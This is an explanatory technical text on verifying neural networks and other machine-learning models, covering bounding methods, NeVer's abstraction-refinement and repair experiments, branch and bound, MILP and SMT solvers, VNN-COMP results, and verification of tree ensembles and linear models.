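*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem by adjusting the slopes automatically. Its method, now known as α-CROWN, starts from slopes like CROWN's and changes them step by step to tighten the bound, much as training changes weights. In the example, the bound is 2 − 2a as a rises from 0 to 1/4, so it falls; beyond 1/4 the bound is 6a, so it rises again. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any point and remain sound.

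| Method | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f | Proves f ≤ 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 1 | – |
| Interval arithmetic | −2 | 2 | No |
| CROWN's fixed rule | −2 | 2 | No |
| Zonotope | −1 | 1.5 | No |
| Optimised slopes | −1 | 1.5 | No |

Straight lines can also enclose smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues use tangents and lines between points on the curve, with separate rules for the parts that bend upwards and downwards. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) presents a method that optimises such lines for many kinds of curve. In the paper's experiments, the method proved more properties than α-CROWN, but it usually took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on networks that recognise handwritten digits.

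### Why better lines cannot prove the property

No choice of lines would bring the example's bound below 1.5. For an unstable unit, the upper line and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU over the unit's input range. A verifier can use all three lines at once by solving a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints. The triangles for h1 and h2 allow z = 1, h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0, which gives f = 1.5. This is a spurious counterexample to "f is at most 1.2", since the actual network outputs 1 when z = 1.

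Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of methods that approximate units one at a time all face the same limit. They used more than 22 years of processor time to measure how much this limit matters in practice. For networks that classify small images, they calculated the largest change to an image for which the best possible method in this family could prove that the classification stays the same. A search for counterexamples found them only with changes 1.5 to 5 times larger. The smallest change that alters the classification lies between these two sizes. The largest change that the best method could prove safe was only slightly larger than the one a much faster method could.

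Xu and colleagues showed that optimised slopes can match the linear program when both use the same ranges for the units' inputs. In deep networks, optimised slopes can do better than the linear program because the optimisation can also narrow those ranges. This gives no improvement in the example, since the ranges of z and z − 1 are already exact.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the looseness to the set of unit inputs over which the lines must hold. α-CROWN allows each unit's input to vary separately within its range. In the example, this includes an input of 2 to the first unit together with −3 to the second, which cannot occur because the second input is always one less than the first. If a bound had to hold only for pairs that can occur, the constant 1 would be valid and would prove the property.

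Chiu and colleagues propose a method that keeps more of the connection between the inputs of different units. They designed it for input changes whose total size, measured as straight-line distance, stays within a limit. On five image classifiers, it raised the share of images whose classifications could be proved robust by 17 to 57.5 percent over earlier methods.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the limit with a tighter approximation of single units. That would not help in the example, because each unit depends on only one input and the triangle is already the tightest convex shape. The verifier has to analyze both units together, or split the input range into cases and bound each case separately.

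### Bounding in current tools

In the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which uses bounding without splitting. It searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN. SuperSimple proved 544 properties, while the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combined similar bounds with splitting and proved 1,982. This comparison understates what bounding alone can do, because SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the benchmarks and the winner took part in 24. The gap was much smaller for false properties, where SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and the winner found 1,182.

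Zonotopes also remain competitive. PyRAT, which uses several versions of them, finished third. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a refinement that constrains a ReLU's output to be at least 0 and at least its input. This cuts the parallelogram of an ordinary zonotope down to the triangle.

A program that implements a sound method can still be unsound, because computers round numbers. A bound that is correct on paper can end up slightly too low after millions of rounded operations. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that Luna, like other leading tools, is sound only up to rounding errors. Some tools do account for rounding, including DeepZ, the zonotope verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, and PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor.

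Programming mistakes are another risk. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. These counts also include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not show how often each tool claimed to have proved a false property. Vibecheck, which placed second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

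### NeVer and the robot arm

A verifier that finds a spurious counterexample can make its abstraction more precise and try again. Pulina and Tacchella (2010) took this approach in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, eight years before CROWN. Their program, NeVer, was the first to combine automated verification with repair. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) credit the study with being first in both automated verification and repair in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote. They mention an analytical method from 2001 as a forerunner, but that method did not verify networks algorithmically.

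The network in the study takes the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm, the PUMA 500, and predicts the position of the arm's end along one axis. It has one hidden layer of three sigmoid units, and 25 weights and biases in total. Training took 0.64 seconds and used 141 examples from a simulator, all with positions within 0.35 m of the centre of the workspace.

To estimate the network's error, Pulina and Tacchella left out one example at a time, trained on the other 140 and compared the prediction for the missing example with its correct position. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 0.024 m, and the largest single error was 0.123 m. They considered this accuracy very satisfactory by ordinary standards. They then asked whether any combination of joint angles in the input range could produce a prediction outside ±0.35 m.

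### Replacing the sigmoid with boxes

Logical solvers have difficulty with the exponential function in the sigmoid, so NeVer replaces the curve with a row of boxes of width p. The sigmoid always rises, and its maximum slope is 1/4, at zero, so it rises by at most p/4 over a distance p. If the bottom of a box is at the curve's height on the left edge and the box is p/4 tall, it must contain the curve across its whole width.

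NeVer starts with p = 0.5, which makes each box 0.125 high. For example, as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to about 0.622, and the box extends from 0.5 to 0.625. At each end, where the curve is nearly flat, one long box covers all outputs below p/4 or above 1 − p/4.

The boxes contain every value of the sigmoid, and interval arithmetic preserves this containment through the additions and multiplications that follow. The abstract network's outputs therefore include all of the real network's outputs, so the method is sound. For any one input, boxes of width p give each unit's output to within p/4 and the final output to within p/4 times the sum of the absolute values of the three output weights. Halving p halves this uncertainty.

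### Refining after a spurious counterexample

NeVer passes the abstract network to a solver called HySAT, together with the limits on the output, and repeats the following steps:

1. HySAT searches for a range of joint angles that lets the abstract network exceed the limits. If no such range exists, the property is proved.
2. If HySAT finds one, NeVer runs the real network on the midpoint of the range. An output outside the limits is a real counterexample, and the search ends.
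3. If the real output is within the limits, the counterexample is spurious. NeVer divides p by 1.1 and starts again.

Pulina and Tacchella say that the counterexample triggers the refinement but does not guide it, because NeVer narrows every box equally regardless of where the counterexample lies.

They first tested the limit of ±0.35 m and widened it until NeVer found a proof:

| Limit on the prediction | Result | Rounds | Total time |
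|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.35 m | Real violation | 8 | 1.95 s |
| ±0.45 m | Real violation | 9 | 3.15 s |
| ±0.55 m | Real violation | 12 | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 m | Proved | 11 | 6.16 s |
| ±0.6 m | Proved | 1 | 0.79 s |
| ±0.65 m | Proved | 1 | 0.80 s |

The proof at ±0.575 m needed ten refinements, which reduced p from 0.5 to about 0.19. The tests place the network's most extreme prediction between 0.55 and 0.575 m from the centre. That is at least 0.2 m beyond any position in the training set, a gap more than eight times the estimated error. The narrowest provable limit was 64 percent wider than the one the researchers wanted.

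Starting with very small boxes would have avoided the refinements, but the check would have taken far longer. Setting p = 0.5 is enough to prove the limit of ±0.65 m, and HySAT did so in 0.13 seconds. The same check took 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. The time grows because smaller boxes create many more combinations, even though HySAT can rule out many of them together. At p = 0.5, about ten boxes cover a sigmoid, so three units have up to 1,000 combinations. At p = 0.005, each sigmoid needs nearly 2,700 boxes, and there are about 19 billion combinations.

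Refinement may run forever without giving an answer. If the largest output exactly equals the limit, the abstract network may slightly exceed it no matter how small p becomes. The commentary *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* therefore describes the abstraction as sound but not complete.

According to the same commentary, the task may not have needed verification. An engineer can use geometry to calculate the arm's position exactly from its joint angles, without a learned model. An engineer could also keep the network's output within limits by replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. This would satisfy the property but would not make the prediction right. For one set of joint angles in the study, the network predicted 0.484 m when the simulator gave 0.17 m. Capping the prediction at 0.35 m would still leave an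 error of 0.18 m.

A network could satisfy this property and still make large errors within the limits. An accurate prediction could also violate the property. All 141 training positions lie within ±0.35 m, but other combinations of angles in the input range might move the arm further out.

### Repair with spurious counterexamples

Pulina and Tacchella suspected that a spurious counterexample marks a weak spot in the real network. The network's actual output for that input is acceptable, but a small loss of precision would push it over the limit. They therefore tested whether adding such inputs to the training set would produce a network whose outputs could be proven to stay within tighter limits.

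They took the first spurious counterexample that NeVer found while checking ±0.575 m, the input with the prediction of 0.484 m. They labelled it with the simulator's correct position, 0.17 m, added it to the 141 training examples and trained a new network. NeVer could now prove a limit of ±0.4 m.

Any extra example might have helped, so the researchers included a control. They picked ten joint positions at random, labelled them with the simulator and trained ten more networks, each on the original data plus one of these positions. They then repeated the whole experiment, starting from the 142 examples that included the first counterexample.

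| Provable limit | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding an example | ±0.575 m | ±0.4 m |
| After adding a spurious counterexample | ±0.4 m | ±0.355 m |
| After adding a random position (ten networks) | ±0.47 to ±0.6 m | ±0.4 to ±0.56 m |

Two well-chosen examples brought the provable limit to within 5 mm of the target. The counterexample did better than all ten random positions in both rounds. If it were no more useful than a random position, it would have about a 1 in 11 chance of coming first in each round, and about a 1 in 121 chance of coming first in both if the rounds were independent. This is good evidence that the choice of example mattered here, but the experiment covered only one robot arm and one very small network.

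The controls also show that retraining can undo a repair. In the second round, none of the random positions improved on the limit of ±0.4 m, and at least one loosened the provable limit to ±0.56 m. Pulina and Tacchella warn that adding even a single example can make it impossible to prove a limit that held before, so every retrained network needs a new proof.

A simulator that gives the correct answer is often unavailable, so the researchers built an automatic version of the repair into NeVer's loop. When NeVer finds a spurious counterexample, it labels the input with the network's own output, adds it to the training set, retrains the network and reduces p. This version proved a limit of ±0.45 m in three rounds and 3.11 seconds. It found real violations of the limits ±0.35, ±0.4 and ±0.425 m.

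The automatic repair narrowed the provable limit by 0.125 m, leaving it 28 percent wider than the target. Its labels always satisfy the property, since a counterexample is spurious only if the real output is within the limits. Training on them may help keep the next network's outputs from shifting near a weak spot. But the labels can be wrong. If NeVer had used its own label for the first counterexample in the simulator experiment, it would have trained the next network to repeat an error of 0.31 m.

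Refining the boxes made the repair much more efficient. With p fixed at 0.5, NeVer took 36 rounds and 59 seconds to reach the same limit of ±0.45 m, and it added about a quarter as many examples as the original training set contained. Pulina and Tacchella saw a high risk of overfitting, in which a network matches its training examples closely but predicts poorly elsewhere. They did not report prediction errors for any of the repaired networks, so it is unclear how much the tighter limits reduced accuracy.

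## Exact verification and the limits of size

An exact verifier is sound and complete, so given enough time it ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Bounding alone is incomplete, and it could not show that the two-unit example network never outputs more than 1.2. An exact verifier divides the problem into cases until it no longer has to approximate any unit, and the number of cases limits how large a network it can handle.

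### Splitting the example in two

The example network takes z between −2 and 2 and computes f = h1 − 2·h2, where h1 = ReLU(z) and h2 = ReLU(z − 1). A verifier can check negative and positive values of z separately.

When z is between −2 and 0, neither unit receives a positive input, so f = 0. When z is between 0 and 2, h1 is exactly z. The input to h2 now lies between −1 and 1, so this unit still needs a straight line below it. With the line h2 ≥ a(z − 1),

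f ≤ z − 2a(z − 1) = (1 − 2a)z + 2a.

The right-hand side is 2a at z = 0 and 2 − 2a at z = 2. A slope of 1/2 makes both equal to 1, so f never exceeds 1 in either half. This proves the property, and the bound now equals the true maximum.

The slope still matters after the split. CROWN's fixed rule would choose a slope of 1 for h2, which gives a bound of 2, and the verifier would have to split again at z = 1. After that, the network equals 0, z or 2 − z on each piece, and no approximation remains.

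### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers automate this process with a method called branch and bound:

1. The verifier bounds the output over the whole set of inputs. If the bound satisfies the property, the search ends with a proof.
2. If not, the verifier runs the real network on some promising inputs. An input that violates the property ends the search with a counterexample.
3. If neither step gives an answer, the verifier splits the problem in two and repeats the steps on each part.

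One way to split is to choose an unstable unit and consider negative and positive inputs to it separately. This always finishes on a ReLU network, because once the verifier has fixed the sign of every unit's input, the network is a linear formula and a linear program finds its exact maximum.

The alternative is to split the range of one of the network's inputs. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. But a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving every range once would create 2^3,072 parts. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

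The choice of unit can decide how much work remains. Suppose the verifier splits the example at h2 instead. In the part where z is at most 1, h2 is 0, and the upper line for h1 gives f ≤ (z + 2)/2. A verifier that remembered only the original input range would evaluate this line at z = 2, which lies outside the part, and get 2. α,β-CROWN corrects this by adding a multiple of the split's own condition. Since 1 − z is never negative in this part,

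f ≤ (z + 2)/2 + β(1 − z)

for any β of at least 0. Setting β to 1/2 makes the right-hand side exactly 1.5. That is still above 1.2, so the verifier must split again or recalculate the range of h1's input, whereas the split at h1 settled the property at once.

### Mixed-integer programs

A MILP describes the whole network at once and leaves the case analysis to a general-purpose solver. Stable units need only linear constraints. For an unstable unit with input x between l and u and output y, the program adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

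- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ x − l(1 − d)

If d is 1, the constraints force y = x and allow only x ≥ 0. If d is 0, they force y = 0 and allow only x ≤ 0. The constraints describe the ReLU exactly but require one binary variable per unstable unit.

The solver starts by allowing d to take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating d from the last two constraints gives y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle used for bounding. In the example, this relaxed problem has a maximum of 1.5, with d = 0.75 for h1. The solver then tries the two permitted values of d. The output is at most 0 when d = 0 and at most 1 when d = 1, so the true maximum is 1.

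Tight values of l and u shrink the triangle, and they may show that a unit is stable and needs no binary variable. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN therefore calculates the ranges with its own bounding method before it calls a MILP solver.

### SMT solvers

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. The verifier gives it a formula that combines the precondition, the network and the negation of the requirement. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. In the example, the formula contains f > 1.2 and, for each unit, an either-or statement such as "either z ≥ 0 and h1 = z, or z ≤ 0 and h1 = 0".

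These solvers can learn from contradictions. If the solver assumes that h1 is off and h2 is on, z must be both at most 0 and at least 1. The solver records that this pair of states is impossible and never tries it again. In a larger network, one such rule about two units removes a quarter of all the combinations. NeuralSAT combines this kind of learning with abstraction.

The solver Reluplex avoids many splits by postponing them. It first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the link between each unit's input and output. It then corrects, one at a time, the units that violate this link, and splits only on those it has to correct repeatedly.

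### Why verification is hard in the worst case

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check but apparently hard to find. An algorithm that solved any one of these problems in time that grew only polynomially with the problem's size could be used to solve all of them in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists.

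Checking is easy because a computer only has to know which units are on at a counterexample, and a linear program does the rest. Finding a counterexample can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem known as 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

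ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting one such unit per clause from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

The network's inputs could also be fractions, so it needs another output to rule them out. For each variable A, ReLU(A) − 2·ReLU(A − 0.5) is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that decides whether the main output can reach 1 while all these terms are 0 therefore solves the puzzle.

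One benchmark in the annual competition for neural network verifiers consists of 100 such puzzles, with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, which need as many as 700 hidden units (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a tool called CORA solved all 100. PyRAT found satisfying assignments for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved unsatisfiability for only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and good tools can still solve many particular problems with hundreds of units.

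### Unstable units and parameters

A network with k unstable units has at most 2^k cases. A stable unit adds arithmetic but no cases, however many weights it has. The number of unstable units depends on the property as well as the network, because a wider range of inputs makes more units change sign. If the example's property covered only z between 1.5 and 2, both units would always be on, and the network would compute 2 − z.

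A program called Relusplitter makes verification harder by exploiting this. It rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but more units are unstable. A simple version of the idea starts with a unit whose input x is always between 1 and 3, so that it just outputs x. The expression

2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x)

gives the same output using two unstable units. The new network has exactly the same properties as the old one, but a verifier may take much longer to prove them.

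### ACAS Xu in 2017 and now

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times the size of the largest networks anyone had verified before. These networks have 50 units in each of their six layers and about 13,000 parameters, slightly more than the versions Julian and colleagues described. Each network assigns a score to each of the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The competition still uses these properties, testing the first four on every network and each of the others on one, for 186 problems in total.

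| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Competition, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved on 41 networks, unfinished on 4 | Holds on all 45 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the highest cost | False on nearly all networks tried | False on 39, holds on 6 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | Holds on 42, false on 3 |
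| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | Holds on 42, false on 3 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | Proved in 5 hours | Holds |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved in 50 hours | Holds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Unfinished | False |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or another weak left | False, in 11 hours | False |
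| 9. Intruder near after a weak right: strong left turn | Proved in 28 hours | Holds |
| 10. Intruder far away, after a different earlier advisory: "clear of conflict" | Proved in 5.5 hours | Holds |

The counterexamples differ in seriousness. In those to property 2, the network advises a turn away from a distant, slow aircraft, which is more of a nuisance than a danger. Properties 3 and 4 fail only on three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. These networks handle encounters in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time, so "clear of conflict" may be the right advice and the properties may be wrong.

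Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of property 1, compared with 11 minutes for property 3 and 5 minutes for property 4. Properties 3 and 4 cover a much smaller range of positions and speeds. The networks are all the same size, so the difference comes from the properties, not the number of parameters.

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN typically took six to nine seconds, including about six to start the program. nnenum, on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, usually took one to three seconds, and just over a minute at worst. It proved property 6, which had taken Reluplex 50 hours, in 4.7 seconds. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7 in 6.4 seconds. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but better algorithms must account for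 much of the nearly 40,000-fold speedup on property 6.

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) gives this check as a worked example in MATLAB, which many engineers already use, so running it no longer requires research software.

### VNN-COMP 2025

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A right answer gets 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer gets zero. A tool therefore gains from guessing only if its guesses are right more than 15 times in 16. CORA solved 11 of the 12 problems in one benchmark but got the other wrong, which left it with −40 points and a score of zero for that benchmark.

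The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, then add up each tool's scores. Of the seven tools ranked in 2025, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track. The table below shows how many problems each of the three solved in ten of the benchmarks, including two from an extended track.

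| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,070 | 978 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 |
| Logic puzzles | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 59 |
| Vision transformers (extended) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 67 | 83 |
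| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 150 | 146 | 139 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 153 | 152 | 148 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 129 | 112 | 86 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 | 153 | 103 |
| VGGNet16 (extended) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | did not enter | 14 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGGNet16, an image classifier with more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units stable. The safety certificates have some of the smallest networks in the table, yet neither NeuralSAT nor PyRAT solved them all. Kaulen and colleagues point out that these properties cover every state the controlled system can be in, not just small regions around examples.

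The percentages also depend on how the proposers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, they removed cases that simple bounding could prove. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks, along with TinyImageNet and several others, and its choices may have favoured the kinds of network its tool handles best.

The official ranking also gave two tools points for wrong proofs. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains only false properties, whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. The organisers did not count these proofs as wrong because their strict check rejected counterexamples that missed a limit by a tiny rounding error. When Kaulen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a tolerance of one millionth, NeuralSAT received a penalty of 1,800 points and CORA one of 2,700, but the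 top four tools kept their places.

The verifier that scores the most total points may not be the best one for a given network. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers and found that none was best for all of them. They recommend automatically choosing a verifier for each problem or running several in parallel.

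### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when the main track had grown to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. It settled 94 percent of them. NeuralSAT dropped from second place to fourth, behind PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck, which mixes bounding, MILP and branch and bound.

The competition also introduced a new language for writing properties. Unlike the old one, it can directly describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network, such as monotonicity and equivalence. Developers who need such a property no longer have to build a combined network by hand before using a standard tool. Ladner and colleagues list a new benchmark of 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks that exists only in the new language.

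### Removing units before verification

If unstable units cause most of the difficulty, a developer can make a network easier to verify by training it to have fewer of them. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. They compared weight pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, with neuron pruning, which removes whole units. They retrained each pruned network to recover accuracy.

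The researchers gave three verifiers the same local robustness problems, in which every pixel could change by up to 0.1. Marabou uses SMT, MIPVerify uses MILP, and ERAN combines abstraction with MILP. The table shows how many problems each verifier solved within 600 seconds on the smaller digit network, which has 112 hidden units.

| Version of the network | Hidden units | Weights | Accuracy | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
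|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Half the units removed | 55 | 27,804 | 97.5% | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| Three quarters of the units removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |

Removing three quarters of the units made nearly every problem solvable, although this network kept almost twice as many weights as the weight-pruned one. The network with half its units removed had five times as many weights as the weight-pruned one, yet MIPVerify and ERAN solved more problems on it, while Marabou solved fewer. MIPVerify failed numerically on some problems for the two most heavily pruned networks, and the researchers counted these as unsolved, so the counts of 5 and 16 may be too low.

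Guidotti and colleagues explain that exact methods need extra variables and constraints for every ReLU, whereas removing a weight saves only some arithmetic. To check this, they ran a version of ERAN that uses only abstraction and does not split cases. On the digit networks, it was faster after weight pruning than after neuron pruning, taking 0.23 seconds per problem against 0.40 for the smaller network.

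They found more support in networks that they had trained for neuron pruning but not yet pruned. This training pushes the influence of many units to zero, so MIPVerify could drop those units from its MILP, which then had less than a quarter as many integer variables as the MILP for the weight-pruned network. ERAN solved all 20 problems on the digit network trained this way, even though the network nominally still had 112 units.

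But removing three quarters of the units lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on digits and 4 points on clothing. On digits, a score for robustness under a standard attack also fell from 0.32 to 0.17. The lower robustness could have made the comparison unfair, since counterexamples are often easier to find in a less robust network. To limit this effect, the researchers chose images on which the attack had succeeded against every version of the network or against none.

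Pruning did not always help enough. Removing half of the larger digit network's 224 hidden units let the three verifiers solve only one problem between them. Guidotti and colleagues repeated all the results in the NeVer 2.0 paper. All the verifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so current tools would probably need less pruning.

### Proofs about very small transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have attention layers that multiply parts of the input by weights calculated from the same input. Fixing every ReLU therefore does not make the network linear, so the argument for completeness no longer applies.

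Verification is already difficult for the small vision transformers in VNN-COMP. They have two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters, and they classify small images correctly only about 60 percent of the time. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The properties to be verified allow each pixel to change by at most one of its 255 brightness steps. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 75 of the 200 problems unsolved in 2025.

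A transformer that reads symbols instead of pixels has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can sometimes try them all. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of several integers from 0 to 63. With four integers there are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and running all of them proves the model's exact accuracy. With ten there are more than 10^18, which is too many to run in practice.

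The researchers looked for shorter proofs based on how the model works. The model gives most attention to the largest number and copies that number to its output, so a proof can group inputs by their largest number and assume the worst case for the other numbers. The number of steps then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. These proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least about 98 percent for models whose true accuracy was above 99.9 percent. Even shorter proofs guaranteed about 83 percent at best.

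These proofs concern average accuracy and would allow occasional errors, whereas verifiers usually check properties that allow none. Gross and colleagues identify small irregularities in the weights as the main obstacle to shorter proofs. In practice the irregularities mostly cancel out, but a proof that doesn't account for each one individually has to allow for the worst case, in which they all shift the output in the wrong direction. This worst-case error builds up from one step to the next.

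The models in that work had no ReLU layer. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, extends the approach to a small transformer with one. The transformer adds numbers and returns the remainder after division by a fixed number. The researchers found that its ReLU units together approximate an integral, much as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. They used this to bound the layer's output in time proportional to its number of parameters, without going through the on and off states of its units. But people had to discover the pattern before they could write the proof, and a network trained on a less orderly task may not have such a pattern.

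## Tree ensembles, support vector machines and linear models

Many models that make decisions about people are tree ensembles, linear models or support vector machines rather than neural networks. Data about individuals are usually tabular, and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that practitioners often prefer tree ensembles for such data. Verifiers for these models bound the output or split the problem into cases, as verifiers for neural networks do, but the amount of computation they need varies widely between model types.

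### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. Suppose a credit score is

s = 0.4a − 0.3b + 0.2,

where a stands for income and b for debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. More income always raises the score, and more debt always lowers it. The score is therefore highest at a = 1 and b = 0, where it is 0.6, and lowest at a = 0 and b = 1, where it is −0.1. This proves that s never exceeds 0.7.

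The verifier finds the maximum output of any linear model by setting each input to the upper end of its range if its weight is positive and to the lower end if its weight is negative. This is interval arithmetic, which is exact here because each input appears only once.

Other properties are just as easy to check. The score is monotone in income because income has a positive weight. For individual fairness, suppose a protected attribute is 0 or 1 and has weight w, and two people differ by at most ε in each of the other inputs. Their scores then differ by at most |w| plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the other weights.

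Repairing the model is also simple, but it changes the scores for many inputs. To keep the score at or below 0.5, a developer could lower the constant by 0.1, which would lower everyone's score. Reducing the weight of income to 0.3 would also work, but it would change the score of everyone with any income.

### A single tree

Each comparison in a decision tree tests one input variable against a threshold, so the points that reach a given leaf form a box. To check a bound on the output, a verifier compares the bound with the value stored at each leaf whose box overlaps the property's input range. If a leaf's value violates the bound, any point in the overlap is a counterexample.

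A tree's local robustness at a point depends on the distance to the nearest box with a different answer. Suppose a tree approves an applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.25, and one leaf refuses people with incomes below 0.5 and debts of at least 0.3. To reach that leaf, the applicant's income must fall by just over 0.1 and the debt must rise by 0.05. If each input may change by up to ε, then ε must cover the larger of these changes, so the applicant cannot reach this leaf when ε is 0.1 or less. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that checking every leaf this way takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

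A developer can repair a single tree by changing the value in the faulty leaf. This corrects the output for every input in the leaf's box and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If only part of the box violates the property, the developer can first add a comparison that separates that part.

### Why combinations of leaves multiply

An ensemble adds the outputs of its trees. Suppose one tree outputs 3 if x is below 2 and 0 otherwise, and another outputs 4 if x is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. Adding the largest leaf value from each tree gives an upper bound of 7, but no x is both below 2 and at least 5, so the true maximum is 4. An exact verifier has to work out which leaves the same input can reach.

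*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) calculates that B full trees of depth d have 2^(d·B) combinations of leaves, or about 10^150 for 100 trees of depth 5. No input can reach most of these combinations, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

No method for verifying tree ensembles is likely to be fast in the worst case. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved that deciding whether an ensemble's output can be positive is NP-complete, and robustness verification is at least as hard. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem also used to show that verifying ReLU networks is hard. Each clause becomes a tree, and an input above 0.5 means "true". With m clauses, a tree outputs −m if its clause is false and 1 if it is true, so the total is positive only when every clause is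 true. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, note that later work extended the hardness result to trees that make only one comparison each.

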